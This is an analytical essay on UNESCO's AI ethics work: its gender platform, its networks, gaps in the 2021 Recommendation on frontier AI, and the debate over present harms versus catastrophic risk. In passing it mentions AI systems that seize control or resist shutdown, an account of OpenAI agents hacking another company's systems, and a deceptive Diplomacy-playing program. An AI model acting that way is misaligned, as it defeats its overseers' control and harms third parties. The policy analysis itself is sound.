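The platform's main product is an outlook study on AI and gender. UNESCO (2024) issued it as a 58-page preprint with a prologue by Ramos on 28 October 2024, two days before a conference at its Paris headquarters. The study uses existing research and case studies to examine how the gender chapter could work in practice. It makes nine recommendations and presents the RAM and the EIA as starting points for bringing gender into AI policy, according to IEAI's *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference*. This is reasonable up to a point, because a ministry filling in the RAM already has to look up how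 many women use the internet or study science, but the advice is not independent, since members of a UNESCO platform were recommending UNESCO's tools.

Ramos and Sala opened the conference on 30 October, and one panel discussed applying the RAM with gender in mind. The conference also produced a letter of intent with the Adecco Group, a large recruitment company, on including women in labour market reforms connected to AI. Such a letter commits a company to very little, and it is unclear what came of this one. This account of the conference comes from *Women4Ethical AI Conference*, a summary by Ecuador's academic network, CEDIA. The summary needs some care because it wrongly expands RAM as "Rights, Accountability, and Metrics".

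Only 24 of 138 countries, or about one in six, mentioned gender in their national AI strategies, according to UN Geneva's *AI getting women wrong* (June 2026). That figure may not be much newer than the outlook study, however. The first Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, also covered 138 countries, and if the figure comes from there, it doesn't measure progress since then.

At the Bangkok forum, members discussed the need for data on gender gaps in AI itself, because most countries only have figures for science and technology as a whole. They also wanted more attention to harms that mainly affect women, and funding for the policies, according to IEAI.

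It is unclear who has led the platform since Ramos left. Regnér is the most senior person at UNESCO to have spoken publicly on its subject, urging the Riyadh forum to make use of women's talents in AI.

### The two networks from Bangkok

The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities is for the public bodies that enforce rules on AI, which in many countries are existing data protection or telecoms regulators. A small regulator may have two or three people who understand machine learning, and it often has to examine systems from the same few foreign companies as its neighbours. If one regulator has already worked out which documents to demand from a supplier, it can save the others months by telling them. UNESCO had some experience from a project on AI supervision that it started with the Dutch digital infrastructure authority in 2023.

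The network met in a closed session on the first day in Bangkok. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, sent its head of AI (CNPD, 2025). Attendees heard about the network's aims and the benefits of joining. The network already had members before its public launch, and they used the session to discuss what to work on first.

The Global Network of Civil Society and Academia is meant to give people outside government more influence over AI policy, but it has no obvious way to do this, because it has no vote at UNESCO and governments can ignore it. It could start with the national teams that carry out country assessments, since UNESCO already suggests that they include academics and civil society. If the network could propose independent members and publish its own comments on draft reports, ministries would find it harder to tone down the findings.

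Neither network seems to have published anything substantial since its launch. This is more worrying for the civil society network, whose influence depends on being heard, than for the regulators, who can help each other a lot in private.

### What has come out of it

The most concrete results are publications. These include the outlook study, the country reports on the observatory, and the proceedings of the Bangkok research workshop, which UNESCO released in January 2026. The proceedings contain 36 abstracts chosen through an open call, and the organisers recognised 12 of the papers. Abstracts help readers find people who work on a subject, but they are too short for readers to check the research.

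UNESCO's most rigorous publication on gender came from outside these groups. In March 2024, UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector and IRCAI published tests of three language models, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. One of the models placed women in domestic roles four times as often as men. Those models are now obsolete, but someone could repeat the tests on new ones, so the study is a better template for future work than another conference.

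Advice is harder to attribute. AIEB and UNESCO's staff have certainly given some, and a RAM report records part of it, but the reader usually can't separate an outside expert's contribution from the consultant's or the ministry's. No national law seems traceable to a forum or to any of the networks. Chile comes closest. Its officials attended the first two forums, and an AI bill followed three months after the second forum, held in Slovenia, but Chile's RAM report and its own politics explain that bill better than attendance at that forum does.

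The Riyadh forum was a chance to fill some of these gaps. IRCAI's call for papers for the forum's research workshop, *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), invited researchers to review five years of the Recommendation. A workshop can collect good examples, but researchers choose their own subjects, and few are likely to write about countries where nothing happened.

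## What the leaders have said about frontier AI

UNESCO's leaders have spoken about AI often since 2021, but rarely about frontier AI. Most of their statements refer back to the Recommendation, which the member states adopted a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its wording therefore matters for judging the leaders' later statements.

### What the Recommendation covers and omits

The best-known rule in UNESCO's Recommendation, in paragraph 26, is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. A 2021 news report, South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, described the rule as a ban, which is too strong for a voluntary text. The Recommendation also defines neither practice, so a government can describe its own programme as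 something else. Ramos said at the time that such technologies "are invasive and they infringe on human rights and fundamental freedoms", but named no country or company.

Under paragraph 26, a human should have the final word on any decision that may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. Paragraph 36 is looser because it keeps life-and-death decisions from AI systems only "as a rule". The text never mentions weapons, where the question is most pressing, presumably because military matters fall outside UNESCO's mandate.

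Paragraph 68 rules out legal personality for AI systems. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that responsibility must always lie with a human being, but the wording is "natural or legal persons", so a company can also be responsible. This is one of the more useful provisions for frontier AI because a developer could not escape liability by arguing that an autonomous agent had acted on its own.

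The provisions on human oversight have a bigger gap. They allow people to hand over control to an AI system "in limited contexts", and the choice remains with people. The drafters assumed that an AI system has only the control that people give it. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are mostly thinking of a system that takes control without permission or resists being shut down, and the Recommendation has no provision for either. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts how swarms of autonomous agents built by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. The Recommendation would help a government decide who was responsible for that attack, but it offers much less guidance on preventing similar ones.

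It also contains no capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. The text does not cover protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The word "existential" does appear, but in a sentence about humanity's need for a healthy natural environment.

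UNESCO could probably have developed guidance for frontier models from the existing Recommendation without asking the states to renegotiate it. Paragraph 64 calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". Under paragraph 51, developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them. Other paragraphs support protection for whistleblowers and research into malicious uses. The Recommendation also covers AI systems throughout their life, starting with research, so it does not exempt work inside a laboratory.

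### Ramos on regulation

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Ramos and Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, published an article setting out a position on who should govern AI. *AI in the common interest* (Ramos and Mazzucato, 2022) opens with three stories from that year's news. Elon Musk had fired most of Twitter's content moderators and planned to rely on AI instead. Meta employees had built a program that could beat most people at Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate and often deceive each other. Officials in Shenzhen were tracking the movement of people and traffic through thousands of phones and other 5G devices.

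Of the three examples, the Diplomacy program is the most relevant to concerns about losing control of AI. Ramos and Mazzucato saw the same problem in all three, with companies and officials deploying technology in a vacuum. They asked, "Who is in charge here?" They wanted capable governments to take charge by attaching conditions to public funding and requiring large technology companies to be more open.

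Ramos made a more demanding argument in an interview in April 2023. She said the question was no longer whether to regulate AI but how, and that technology should have to meet quality standards before it goes on sale, as medicines do, according to CILAC Forum's *Manu González Pascual*, a page that collects the interviewer's articles. The comparison goes further than the Recommendation, because a drug company has to convince a regulator that its product is safe, while the Recommendation leaves most of the testing to developers. Her argument amounts to a rejection of self-regulation, and many people who fear a catastrophe would support it too. But a check before sale would miss a model that a company uses only internally.

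Governments can't regulate AI without people who understand the technology. At a film festival in Guanajuato, Mexico, Ramos said that governments needed to know how to regulate AI as well as to do it (Márquez, 2023, *Gabriela Ramos, Unesco*). She added that China and the United States had supplied 80 percent of private investment in AI between 2013 and 2021. Most member states are therefore trying to regulate products that companies elsewhere design and pay for, which is a large part of the case for UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM).

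In February 2024 Ramos told Arévalo, a reporter for the Spanish news agency EFE, that UNESCO's new online observatory would be a kind of mirror, showing what states were doing beyond grand declarations. This was a good standard, but UNESCO's own figures for country assessments still don't meet it.

Ramos's public warnings were about inequality and discrimination. At the Paris Peace Forum in 2024, she said that AI could widen the gap between countries because so few of them develop it, according to GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos*. Her article *From code to cooperation* (Mail & Guardian, June 2025) contrasted a future in which technology helps to cure diseases and close gaps in learning with one in which digital tools "deepen inequality, automate discrimination and erode democratic values".

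Ramos was aware of what the newest models could do. The slides for *Incentivos para la Inteligencia Artificial del bien común*, a talk she gave during the 2025 campaign for Director-General, list AI agents, falling computing costs and saturated benchmarks (tests on which the best models score near the maximum). But she presented these as recent trends, and the talk was about investment, innovation and inclusion. Her position was consistent from 2022 to 2025, perhaps a little too consistent given how much the models had changed.

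### UNESCO and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. El Mundo (2023) reported that nearly 3,000 people had signed by early April, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Stuart Russell, who had given a keynote at UNESCO's Prague forum less than four months earlier, was among the first signatories.

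UNESCO responded on 30 March by calling on governments to implement the Recommendation fully and immediately, according to CGTN's *UN urges AI ethics recommendation enforcement after GPT-4 pause call* (2023). Fox News reported that Azoulay called stronger ethical rules for AI "the challenge of our time" and said it was "high time" for national strategies and regulations. UNESCO neither supported nor opposed a pause in its statement.

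According to the press release reprinted in Coordinates' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Recommendation "provides all the necessary safeguards". This was wrong, at least as an answer to the letter. The signatories feared that laboratories were training systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. A government that had fully implemented the Recommendation would still have had no rule for deciding when a training run was too dangerous to start.

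One can sympathise with Azoulay, because as Director-General she worked for member states that had agreed on the Recommendation but not on a pause. She was also right that governments needed to make rules, since the laboratories did not pause. But UNESCO overstated its case again at the Slovenian forum in February 2024. In its press release *AI Ethics*, UNESCO wrote that the eight companies' voluntary agreement "compels the companies" to guarantee human rights in their work on AI.

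Ramos seems to have made no public statement on the pause letter or on the risk of human extinction. The interview comparing AI with medicines came out about three weeks after UNESCO's response, so people were certainly discussing the subject at the time. It is also unclear what she thought of the AI safety summits, the meetings between governments and AI companies that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. She may have had doubts about the whole subject or left it to Azoulay, but both explanations are guesses.

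Ramos also co-chaired the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, which UNESCO and ITU lead together and which coordinates work on AI across UN agencies. In 2022 the heads of those agencies endorsed the group's ten principles for the UN's own use of AI, which follow the Recommendation closely. In 2024 the group published a white paper on what existing UN bodies and agreements could contribute to governing AI. The principles are worthwhile because UN agencies hold data on refugees and other people who can't easily refuse to provide it, but they place no obligations on the companies that build frontier models.

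### Ramos after UNESCO

Ramos is a research affiliate at Oxford and a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI. Her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also lists a chapter on economics for a book about AI, regular articles for Project Syndicate, and a role as co-chair of an international task force on what companies should disclose about inequality.

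Ramos's affiliations with IAPS and the Oxford group don't show that her priorities have changed, although both pay much more attention to frontier AI than UNESCO does. Institutes of this kind often recruit people who know how governments negotiate, whatever their views on extinction. A better test would be to compare the articles of 2022 and 2025 with something she wrote in 2026, but she seems to have published no article on frontier AI that year. The profile describes her UNESCO years in terms of human rights and democratic values, much as she did at the time.

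### Present harms or catastrophe first

The case for putting catastrophe first depends on irreversibility. When an ordinary technology does harm, a society can compensate the victims, change the law and try again. It could not do this after losing control of systems more capable than itself, so it has to take precautions before the evidence is conclusive. Russell has made similar arguments for years. In a passage El Mundo quotes, he writes that the march towards superhuman intelligence seems unstoppable, but that success could be the ruin of the human race.

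In 2023, many researchers and AI executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People inside the companies have since become blunter. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed with the warning and put the chance of such an outcome above 10 percent. Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) reports both statements but opposes slowing AI down.

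Some people give priority to the harms AI already causes, such as when a biased system refuses someone a loan or a job. They reason that politicians have limited time, and that there is evidence of these harms and often a law that could address them. They also think talk of extinction helps the companies. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why developers kept improving a technology they feared so much, and cited the linguist Emily Bender among those who doubted the warnings. ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an opinion piece from the same month, rejected "sensationalistic apocalypticism" and called for regulation of the companies' abusive practices and unprecedented power. In 2026, Barrett argued that chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger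 that someone else should prevent, and that the public should treat this as misdirection.

The criticism of the executives is fair, but a warning that suits a company can still be true. Coxon gave up a job to warn of the danger, and Russell is an academic. The argument from catastrophe also has a weakness, because a figure like Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement, and nobody can derive from it how much attention a government should divert from present harms.

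Events have also made the two sets of concerns harder to separate. The attack by OpenAI's agents harmed a company and provided evidence about how well developers control their systems. Barrett mentions an Anthropic report that criminals and state-sponsored groups had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. This misuse is already happening, and its results could be catastrophic.

Even the idea of a moratorium is common to both sides. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that in 2021 the UN's human rights office, then under Michelle Bachelet, recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems that put human rights at high risk. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which advocates a rights-based approach, and they count the Recommendation among the foundations of the UN's work on AI.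 People on both sides can therefore agree on testing before release, outside audits and clear liability. The main question is whether governments should also limit how capable a model may become. A model can meet standards for fairness, transparency and privacy and still be too powerful for its developer to control, so a government that checks only for bias and privacy would have no reason to stop it.

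### El-Enany and Regnér in September 2026

Judging by their own words, Ramos and Azoulay put present harms first, though neither seems to have argued publicly that catastrophic risk was a distraction. El-Enany has moved a little closer to those who worry about catastrophic risk. On 18 September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that there was a risk of AI getting out of control "if we don't intervene", as reported in French in Noovo Info's *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026). AFP cited recent incidents and warnings from researchers as context for the remark, and El-Enany called the debate of the preceding weeks very positive.

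El-Enany's phrase "out of control" could mean systems that escape their developers or an industry that governments have failed to regulate, so that one sentence is weak evidence of his views. He went on to call AI an extraordinary tool that needs ethical, inclusive and fair governance. His more specific worry was that every country wants AI but only some take part in making it, which is close to what Ramos said in Paris two years earlier. He proposed no limit on frontier models.

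Regnér's remarks fit either view. She told the Riyadh forum on 15 September that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace," according to Xinhua. El-Enany had made much the same point a week earlier in Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*, so this was probably an agreed message. He added that no country could close the gap alone. Regnér asked for more international cooperation and fairer participation in governance. Someone worried about extinction could accept all of that and still want to know what the countries would cooperate on.

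El-Enany's most distinctive idea is that UNESCO should be "a true moderator of this global debate". He argued that it already talks to governments, universities, civil society and the largest AI companies. He was due to receive Pope Leo XIV in Paris a week later and called him an indispensable partner. In May the pope had issued an encyclical with a call to "disarm" AI so that it could not dominate people.

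As a moderator, UNESCO would not have to choose between focusing on present harms and on catastrophe, though it would still have to decide which questions get time.

Other UN initiatives compete with UNESCO for a role in AI governance. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where El-Enany was among those who received the Secretary-General (UN Geneva, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The UN also has an independent scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risk, and Maria Ressa, a journalist best known for her work on disinformation, so the panel already brings the two concerns together. According to Hickok and colleagues, the panel's preliminary report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harms to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

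A moderator also needs the main parties to take part. Once the United States withdraws from UNESCO, the members will no longer include the government with the most power over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though El-Enany can still talk to those companies directly.
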